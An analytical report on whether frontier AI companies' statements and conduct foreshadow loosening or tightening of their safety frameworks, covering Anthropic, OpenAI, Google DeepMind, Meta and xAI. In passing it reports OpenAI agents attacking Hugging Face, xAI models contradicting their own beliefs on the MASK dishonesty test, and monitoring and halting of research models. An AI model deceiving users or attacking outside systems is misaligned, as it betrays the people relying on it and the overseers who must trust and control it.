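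- **Research.** It would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones.
- **Release.** It had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News (2026).

Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident. The company would use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of employees had already moved and that more than 100 others would follow, including leaders of work on model capabilities.

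The share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise could have had many causes, but investors at least didn't make the company visibly back down. A six-week delay may not test Hermle and Leicht's argument severely, although Amodei called the delay "substantial".

This is the clearest example in Anthropic's record of public language changing before conduct, in this case by about two and a half months. It differs from the signals this reference covers because Amodei was in charge and was openly arguing for the policy he would later adopt. An executive who plans to loosen a rule has more reason to keep quiet, so observers can't assume that retreats will come with as much notice.

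By the end of November, Anthropic had not added the new measures to its framework. Amodei called them "steps which we hope to formalize over time", and Diario TI describes them as experiments with no permanent commitment. Version 3.1 had already made clear that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, so the company could delay a model without amending the policy. But the same freedom lets it end the delay, or skip the next one, without breaching the policy.

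The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, though this strictest version of the rule is only a proposal. Developers would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. Amodei argues that voluntary rules are not enough, because a single company that ignores them could endanger everyone. This argument is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its unilateral promise in February, and it suggests that his preference for shared rules was sincere.

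The delay may not have been purely voluntary. On the day of the listing, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times story that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This is weak evidence, because Techkoll's article is machine-written and draws on the headline and opening lines of the Financial Times story. If the activated part was the threshold for automated research, the policy may have contributed to the delay.

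Anthropic had invited METR researchers to examine its internal data, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its policy, which is also a doubling. METR's estimate covered "well specified tasks", and the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, which is a stricter baseline than the previous year's rate.

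### Lead times

Each interval below runs from the date outsiders could first see the signal to the date of the later change. Intervals marked "about" use an approximate date.

| Signal | Later change | Lead time | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed testing requirements | Version 2.0 relaxes the rules | None | Anthropic disclosed both on the same day |
| Version 2.0 rewords a promise to pause | Version 3.0 drops the unilateral promise | 16 months | The signal was a framework edit, and a broader promise survived it |
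| Removal of the White House commitments | Version 3.0 | About 12 months | Nothing connects the two |
| Spokesperson defends the policy | Version 3.0 | 9 months | The language was firm, so it pointed the wrong way |
| System card says a threshold is hard to rule out | Version 3.0 replaces the thresholds | 3 months | The complaint did not mention competitors |
| Separate framework for California | Version 3.0 | About 2 months | Anthropic gives another reason for the split |
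| Amodei's September essay | November training delay | About 2.5 months | It preceded a tightening, and of conduct only |

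## What came before the changes at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI?

None of these four companies is a clear case of a company softening its public safety language before its safety framework. OpenAI's best-known change in wording came after the related rule change, so it was not a leading indicator of that change. For Google, Meta and xAI, there is good evidence of how the frameworks changed but little of what executives said in the months before, so the order of events is mostly unknown.

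### OpenAI's sequence

| Date | Event | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework as a "Beta" | Framework text | Starting point |
| 7 February 2025 | OpenAI reaffirms the promises it made at earlier AI summits | Public language | Firm |
| 15 April 2025 | Version 2 loosens 30 of the 32 existing commitments it changes | Framework text | Mostly looser |
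| 17 November 2025 | OpenAI signs a tax filing whose mission statement omits "safely" | Public language | Looser |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a companion document for Californian and EU rules | Framework text | New document |
| 18 August 2026 | Reporters learn that OpenAI will rewrite its framework | Public language | Unclear |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Conduct | Tighter |
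| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Conduct | Tighter |
| 16 to 18 November 2026 | OpenAI names outside assessors and describes new safeguards | Conduct and public language | Tighter |
| Late November 2026 | OpenAI's leaders call for shared limits on AI capabilities | Public language | Tighter |

### Before version 2 of OpenAI's framework

The closest known statement before version 2 suggested that OpenAI would keep its commitments. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments made at previous summits". About two months later, it loosened nearly every existing commitment it changed.

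In the same report, OpenAI called the framework "a living document", a phrase that dates back to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Readers could expect revisions but could not tell which direction they would take. A company is also unlikely to criticise its own rules in a report to governments. Interviews from that winter and archived copies of the OpenAI safety and alignment web page that version 2 links to would be better places to look for early signs.

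Meta's framework offered some early warning of a change at OpenAI. Ten weeks after Meta published it, OpenAI released version 2 of its own framework, with five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. A footnote said Meta's framework had partly informed these criteria. OpenAI then used them to stop tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI might have dropped persuasion anyway, but someone following only its statements would have missed the early warning.

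### What OpenAI loosened in version 2

The most criticised clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

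A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm if criminals can already use an unprotected model from another. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes two critics of the clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it as a sign that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

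Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI requires an 8. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3, the clause could let OpenAI drop to 4. If the competitor later drops to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. OpenAI would always be more careful than its competitor, but the least careful developer would determine how low OpenAI's safeguards could go. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether an adjustment meets it.

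Another passage lets competitors' models influence OpenAI's decisions without those conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor is the baseline risk from dangerous models that other developers have already released. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarise or redact it, so outsiders might not learn that a competitor's model had affected the decision.

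OpenAI announced the competitor clause in its changelog and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post it published with the new version. It left out a change affecting models it fine-tunes (trains further), distils (uses to train a smaller model) or quantizes (compresses). Under this change, if the original model fell below the High threshold, these versions ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

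Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, spotted this change within a day and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Zhu later confirmed that none of the changelog's twelve items mentions it. The exception for a significant increase protects the public only if OpenAI notices the increase, most obviously by testing the modified model.

Version 2 also weakens the promise of outside access by leaving more to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI has third parties evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The Beta version promised to continue giving researchers and governments access, without either condition.

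Before version 2, OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous capabilities if safeguards reduced the risk to "medium" or lower. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model posing more than a "medium" risk, which makes the change sound larger than it was, because that limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. Version 2 replaces the "medium" rating with a test of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which gives OpenAI more room for interpretation.

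### What OpenAI improved

Adler also said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and other specialists praised its clearer risk categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online assessment, judged the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misalignment. OpenAI now required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity capabilities. This requirement looked more important after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

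The same assessment criticized the sections on safeguards for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards should provide, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This helps explain how specialists could praise version 2 while Zhu found that it mostly loosened existing promises, since a company can describe a danger more clearly and still promise less about how it will respond.

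Opinions on persuasion were also divided. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it reasonable for OpenAI to handle the problem through its terms of service, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models got closer to posing them.

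### When "safely" left OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI used to tell the US tax authorities that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that this wording was gone from the latest filing. The mission was now to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities, "benefits all of humanity".

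The wording in OpenAI's filing changed seven months after version 2 of the framework changed the rules. The filing covers 2024, but Sam Altman's signature on OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025) is dated 17 November 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that the form became public that month. Anyone who dated the new wording by the tax year would place it before version 2 and might mistake it for an early warning.

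The omission of "safely" from the tax form is a weak signal, even as a lagging one. OpenAI had already left the word out of its mission in version 2, though it followed that sentence with a commitment to "safely developing and deploying" capable systems. It had also used nearly the same sentence in its 2018 charter. OpenAI was probably bringing the tax form into line with wording it had long used elsewhere.

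The other deleted phrase, about financial return, seems more closely related to the company's restructuring than to any change in its testing rules. Ebrahim points out that the new wording coincided with OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business increasingly focused on profits. Fortune reports that the non-profit gave up almost three-quarters of its control to investors and employees.

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

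OpenAI had given notice of its next revision in version 2. It wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached it. It did not say whether the new rules would be tighter or looser.

In May 2026, OpenAI's statements still gave no hint that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. In a companion document on how it met Californian and European requirements, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Less than three months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. The attack on Hugging Face happened between the document and the report, and OpenAI could hardly have prepared readers in May for an incident it did not foresee.

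The rewrite also followed a warning about a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI had determined Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI was pausing some training. The event named in version 2 therefore seemed close, if it had not already happened.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by late November 2026. Several other documents could be mistaken for it:

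- **Safety cases.** On 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It offered initial guidelines and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".
- **Model Spec.** On 29 October, OpenAI reorganized its rules for how models should behave around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This document matters to anyone tracking commitments because OpenAI partly relied on it when it moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework.
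- **Safety process.** On 18 November, OpenAI described its current safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The November description includes several demanding practices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and monitors all activity by its most capable research models. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job.

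These present-tense descriptions would count as firm commitments in a framework, but OpenAI published them in a web post. If the rewritten framework includes them, the post will have been an early sign of tighter rules. Otherwise, the post will contain stronger promises than the document meant to govern the company's behaviour.

By then OpenAI was also rating another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, so the model seems to have arrived before the promised update. "Expect to" is on the second rung of Zhu's ladder, which makes this less serious than breaking a promise worded with "will". A firmer rule in version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether the measures OpenAI described elsewhere satisfied that rule depends on which safeguards it had specified and when.

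### OpenAI's conduct and language since the promise

OpenAI acted cautiously while it worked on the rewrite. It decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, one of its policy executives, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* describes the release as scrapped, whereas EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held the model back because it needed more time to meet safety standards. Version 2 already lists refusals and alignment among the possible safeguards, so OpenAI could have made this decision without any new rule.

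OpenAI also expanded outside access, which it had made more discretionary in April 2025. OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

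This is probably more access than most readers of the Beta version would have expected. But it came after months of political pressure, and OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. The weaker framework text therefore did not prevent greater openness 19 months later, but outsiders could not have relied on that text to get it.

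In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The two suggested measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and with other evaluations. They also said that OpenAI's September pause had hurt the company's competitive position.

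This language is firm, but the request is for standards that developers would set together. Anthropic used a similar argument when it replaced its unilateral promise to hold models back with conditional ones. OpenAI might do the same in its rewrite, for example by requiring itself to stop only if competitors do. This prediction is conjecture, but readers will be able to check it against the new text. If the rewrite keeps or strengthens the existing rule to halt development, the November proposal will have been a false alarm for that kind of weakening.

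### Google: a lost pledge and a vaguer threshold

Google DeepMind has published four labelled versions of its framework:

- **17 May 2024:** version 1.0.
- **4 February 2025:** version 2.0, issued on the day Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.
- **22 September 2025:** version 3.0, which mostly loosened existing commitments.
- **17 April 2026:** version 3.1, which mostly strengthened them.

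Google made the weapons pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Its AI Principles also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. When Google removed the list of prohibited applications in 2025, two senior executives explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead its development.

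Dropping the pledge was itself a weakening. As a warning about the framework, it would have come seven and a half months before version 3.0. But the pledge concerned what Google would build, while the framework covers how it tests for severe risks and responds to them. The strongest connection is competition, since version 3.0's provision on competitors' models also gave Google more room to consider what other companies were doing. That shared theme would not have been enough to predict that Google would loosen particular rules.

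The release of version 2.0 on the day the company dropped the pledge doesn't help much either. Zhu did not trace that revision, so there is no count to show whether it tightened or loosened the framework.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind dropped the "2x" example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also narrowed the threshold, which may matter more. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so.

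If Google DeepMind trained a model that could double the pace of its research but had not yet used it, the old wording would cover the model. Under the new wording, the model would cross the threshold only after it had been used and progress had accelerated. Google DeepMind may have other tests that would flag the model sooner.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework shows that a developer can keep both leading and lagging tests, which OpenAI calls indicators. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by meeting the leading indicator, which is acting as a superhuman research scientist. It can also reach that level by meeting the lagging indicator, which is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

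Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. According to Zhu's coding, it clearly identified none of the 17 commitments it loosened in version 3.0 and none of the six it loosened in version 3.1. But it identified three of the seven it strengthened in version 3.0 and eight of the ten it strengthened in version 3.1. Even allowing for the lower reliability of the disclosure codes, this is strong evidence for the pattern that decoupling predicts.

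Google DeepMind loosened something in the revision after version 3.0, but the revision overall was not the continued retreat that someone might have predicted from version 3.0. It is unclear whether the company's executives had criticised the old research threshold before September 2025 or argued for stricter rules before April 2026.

### Meta: "Do not release" becomes "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta published version 1.1 of its framework on 3 February 2025. That March, it replaced the file with an edited one, still labelled version 1.1. The edits narrowed the framework's scope and changed the trigger for Meta's promise not to release a model, from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Zhu counts both edits as material. On 7 April 2026, Meta issued version 2 under a new title, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

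The main change in version 2 was to the measure for models at the "high" risk level, meaning those that could provide significant help towards a catastrophic outcome. It went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta listed this change explicitly in its changelog, so readers could find it easily, unlike the edits of March 2025.

The retreat looks smaller in the full wording than the two labels suggest. Under the earlier version, Meta also had to reduce the risk of such a model to "moderate" levels, which could imply that it might release the model once it had done so. Under version 2, Meta must have strong additional evidence that its safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or below. Zhu therefore coded the change as mixed, which counts as a weakening.

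How much Meta gave up depends on what "Do not release" meant in the old text. If it applied based on what a model could do without safeguards, Meta abandoned a firm ban, and anyone relying on that reading lost an important protection. If the ban ended once safeguards had lowered the risk, version 2 mainly explains what evidence Meta needs before release. It is unclear from the changelog which reading Meta intended.

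Zhu's figures imply that Meta's changelog did not clearly identify 42 of the company's 57 new commitments, compared with six of the 11 it loosened. A company trying only to look good would presumably have advertised more of its new commitments. Structural secrecy may explain these omissions better than an attempt to hide bad news.

The earliest known sign of looser rules at Meta came in March 2025, when the company edited its framework file without announcing the change. One loosening therefore preceded another, as at Anthropic. The edit came just over a year before version 2, slightly outside the 12-month period used here for predictions. Remarks by Meta's leaders about the release rule during that year could change this assessment.

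### xAI: four revisions without an explanation

| Date | Version | Changed commitments that xAI loosened | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | First draft | Starting point | Starting point |
| 20 February 2025 | Second draft | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| 20 August 2025 | Risk Management Framework | 17 of 27 | 7 |
| 30 December 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 1 of 4 | 5 |
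| 30 June 2026 | Updated version of the December framework | 24 of 34 | 10 |

xAI labelled both February documents "Draft", which gave readers reason to expect changes. But it didn't help readers find those changes afterwards, as Zhu found no explanation for any of the four revisions. There is therefore not even a statement from the day of the change to use in comparing xAI's language with its rules.

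In the August 2025 version, xAI dropped its promise of outside testing for its safeguards. An observer would have had to compare that version with the February draft to learn that xAI could now use its own staff for the testing.

Two days later, xAI replaced the August file and removed "AISI" (an abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute) from a list of organisations with which it said it had identified topics for its biological weapons filters. Zhu did not count this as a material change because the list describes past work. xAI may have been correcting a mistake, but it gave no explanation.

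If companies weaken their safety commitments to avoid legal penalties, xAI should have loosened its framework just before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Instead, the version dated 30 December 2025 strengthened three existing commitments, loosened one and added five. This is only weak evidence against the legal explanation, because the revision was small.

xAI then loosened 24 commitments in June 2026, including its numerical limit on dishonesty. If SB 53 covers xAI and these edits amount to a "material modification", the company had 30 days to publish a justification. Zhu's failure to find one does not prove that xAI broke the law, because the company may have published it elsewhere or judged that the changes were not material. But it does show that a legal duty to explain a revision does not guarantee that outsiders will find the explanation.

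### Sorting the cases

In the table below, "together" means that the earliest known language appeared on the same day as the rule change. Finding an earlier interview on the same subject would move a case to "language first". Executives' remarks from the year before each new version would be the most useful place to search, especially for changes the companies never explained.

| Case | Order | Interval | Main reason for doubt |
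|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises to rewrite its framework | Language first | More than 3 months so far | The new version has not appeared, and it may be stricter |
| OpenAI adds the competitor clause | Together | Same day | Earlier remarks about competitors may exist |
| Google drops its weapons pledge and issues version 2.0 | Together | Same day | The subjects differ, and version 2.0 may not have loosened the framework |
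| Meta adopts "Deploy with mitigations" | Together | Same day | Earlier remarks about the release rule may exist |
| "Safely" leaves OpenAI's tax filing | Rule first | 7 months after version 2 | OpenAI had used the shorter mission elsewhere since 2018 |
| OpenAI loosens its rules on modified models and outside access | Undetermined | Unknown | OpenAI left both changes out of its changelog |
| Google DeepMind makes its research threshold vaguer | Undetermined | Unknown | The lost weapons pledge came earlier but concerned another subject |
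| Google DeepMind strengthens most changed commitments in version 3.1 | Undetermined | Unknown | Earlier calls for stricter rules may exist |
| xAI revises its framework four times | Undetermined | Unknown | xAI published no known explanation |

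## Do a company's actions give earlier warning than its words?

A company's actions sometimes give earlier warning than its words. Ten months before xAI removed one of its safety limits, it released a model that exceeded that limit, and the figures were public at the time. But two disputes over conduct at OpenAI and Google in February 2026 have not led to any known weakening of the rules involved.

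Outsiders can often date an action more easily than a change in tone, and can sometimes compare it directly with a written rule. But they see only some of what a company does, and may see it late.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In the framework it issued on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) required a model to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before deployment. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains that the tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, separately finds out what the model believes, and then compares the two answers.

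Suppose a prompt tells a model to promote a product with a known fault. If the model tells a customer that the product has no fault, but acknowledges the fault when asked neutrally, its denial counts as a lie. If its neutral answers keep changing, it has no consistent belief to contradict, so the denial doesn't count as a lie.

dishonesty rate = questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief / all questions

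xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gives a rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model. The rate for Grok 4, the company's general-purpose model, was 43 per cent.

xAI's defence was that it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The results therefore did "not currently pose serious concerns". xAI also suggested that its safety training might have raised the rate, by teaching the model to answer every request that didn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited.

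The defence is weaker than it looks, because xAI wrote in the same document that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when the model can act by itself, as coding agents do. Gallagher also describes xAI as arguing that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model, but xAI didn't make that argument or mention the threshold in the model card.

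xAI had a better defence available in the framework's last section, which allows that the benefits of a particular type of release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example is a model with dangerous hacking abilities that xAI releases only to trusted parties for defensive use. xAI offered Grok Code Fast 1 much more widely, through its business API and other companies' products, and published no comparison of benefits and risks. The release looks like a breach, although the clause is loose enough for xAI to dispute that.

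The breach may not have been dangerous. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published about two weeks after the framework, argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If that is right, removing the limit later did little to reduce safety. The release still gave evidence of how xAI would treat a numerical limit when a model failed to meet it.

| Date | Event | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
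|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | xAI issues a framework with the limit | Must be below 50% |
| 26 August 2025 | Model card for Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| 17 November 2025 | Model card for Grok 4.1 | 49% when the model reasons before answering, 46% when it doesn't |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI reissues the framework | Must be below 50% |
| 7 April 2026 | Model card for Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified version of the test |
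| 30 June 2026 | xAI issues a new framework | No numerical limit |

Grok 4.1 passed by a single point. (Gallagher calls the 49 per cent an honesty rate, but xAI's figure is for dishonesty.) With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that result is about three points either way:

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

A different set of 1,000 similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit.

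On 30 December, xAI (2025) repeated the limit word for word in a framework that it said complied with California's new law. The case would fit normalization of deviance well if xAI had dropped the limit that winter. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the next result was far below the limit. Because the test had changed, comparisons with earlier models are uncertain, but the published scores don't suggest that the limit was about to block a release.

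xAI removed the limit nearly three months after that result. xAI (2026) now promises to proceed with a model only if it determines that the "systemic risks" are acceptable. It still trains its models against deception, and it was still reporting MASK results when it released Grok 4.6 in August, although it had removed the consequence of failing the test.

European law may explain the rewrite better than the coding model does. The June framework borrows much of its terminology from the EU's Code of Practice, and it took effect about a month before the European Commission's enforcement powers began. That would explain the new structure, but not why xAI didn't also keep the number.

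Whatever the cause, the breach came ten months before the limit disappeared, and xAI published the evidence itself. The limit's wording gave no warning, because it was the same in December as in August.

### Disputed readings at OpenAI and Google

Companies can also depart from a rule by reading it narrowly. Gallagher describes two cases from February 2026, both from investigations by the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. But Gallagher's account includes both companies' replies.

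GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before models at that level are used internally on a large scale. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

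OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to pursue goals of its own. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate this kind of autonomy, so on its reading, the safeguards depend on a finding it can't reliably make.

OpenAI had not published a new version of the framework by late November 2026, more than nine months after the February dispute, so the clause apparently still stands. If the promised rewrite adds an explicit autonomy condition, the dispute will have been an early sign of that change. If it instead requires the safeguards for every model rated High, the dispute will have led to a stronger rule.

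On 12 February, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

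An increase of more than 50 points seems material whichever underlying model was used. Google could still have complied, because a duty to evaluate doesn't necessarily include a duty to publish. It says it did evaluate, but outsiders couldn't check this.

Google issued version 3.1 of its framework nine weeks later. Zhu found that it mostly strengthened the existing commitments it changed, though it is unclear whether the clause on new evaluations was among them. The Deep Think dispute was therefore not an early sign of a general retreat in the next version.

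### Late and missing reports

A missing safety report is one of the easiest signals to see. On 17 July 2025, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, which other developers normally publish. The Grok 4 model card is dated 20 August, almost five weeks after Nolan's article. On the same day, xAI issued the framework that loosened most of the existing commitments it changed.

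xAI's actions also didn't match its founder's words. Elon Musk, who runs the company, had for years called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Anyone who judged xAI by his warnings would have expected it to publish more about safety than its competitors did.

Google had a similar delay that spring. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but published no model card until 16 April, explaining that the first release was experimental. Six months after the release, in September, it published version 3.0 of its framework, which mostly loosened existing commitments. Apart from the timing, little connects the delay to the weaker commitments. A late report may just mean that a busy team finished the model before the documentation.

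Missing transparency reports may become a rarer warning sign. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so failing to publish risks a penalty. A company under pressure might instead publish on time but include less, which is harder to notice than a missing report.

### Staff departures, testing time and lobbying

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved it within days. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. OpenAI published version 2 of the framework in April 2025, eleven months after the first closure and six months after the second.

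Leike knew the company well and criticized it early, but his criticism was general. A reader could have concluded from it that safety staff were losing influence, but not that OpenAI would stop tracking persuasion or add a clause about competitors.

Staffing changes at other companies have been misleading signals. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the same month he left OpenAI, which seemed to reflect well on Anthropic's commitment to safety. Five months later, Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy, which mostly loosened existing commitments. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, before it had a safety framework. Six months later, it signed the Seoul commitments and promised to write one.

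The number of departures means little unless you know the team's size and usual turnover, since people also leave for better jobs or because they are tired. Silence from former employees isn't reassuring either, because they may have agreed not to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such agreements, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

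Shorter testing should be a better signal, because it affects the work that a framework is supposed to govern. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. It published version 2 of the framework four days after the report, so it must have largely finished writing it when the report came out. Employees and testers could have seen that testing was getting shorter much earlier, but the public had almost no warning.

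Private lobbying can take even longer to become public. In September 2022, OpenAI gave European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. TIME published it in June 2023. No weakening followed, and six months later OpenAI published its first safety framework. A company can oppose a law while tightening its own rules, perhaps partly to show that the law is unnecessary.

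### Scoring conduct across companies

Individual cases are easy to pick with hindsight. A score that covers many companies in the same way avoids some of that problem.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined promises that companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. The eight commitments included attacking models to find their weaknesses, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reporting on safety tests. The researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, they split one commitment on societal risks into four questions, including whether a company advanced safety research and whether it took steps to protect children.

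Researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators. A company got a point only if its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

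A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it could reflect secrecy rather than inaction. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points.

The scores would have been a poor guide to later weakening. OpenAI scored highest on evidence up to December 2024, and it loosened its framework in version 2 less than four months later. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also among the six highest scorers, and within 14 months of that date each had issued a revision that mostly loosened its framework. This doesn't show that high scores predict weakening, because most of the low scorers had no framework revisions to compare. The study also appeared in August 2025, after OpenAI had made its change.

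The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, measures how much developers disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. Zhu cites it as evidence that transparency has declined after an initial improvement. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored among the lowest. A yearly average also can't show whether one company began to disclose less in the months before it changed a rule.

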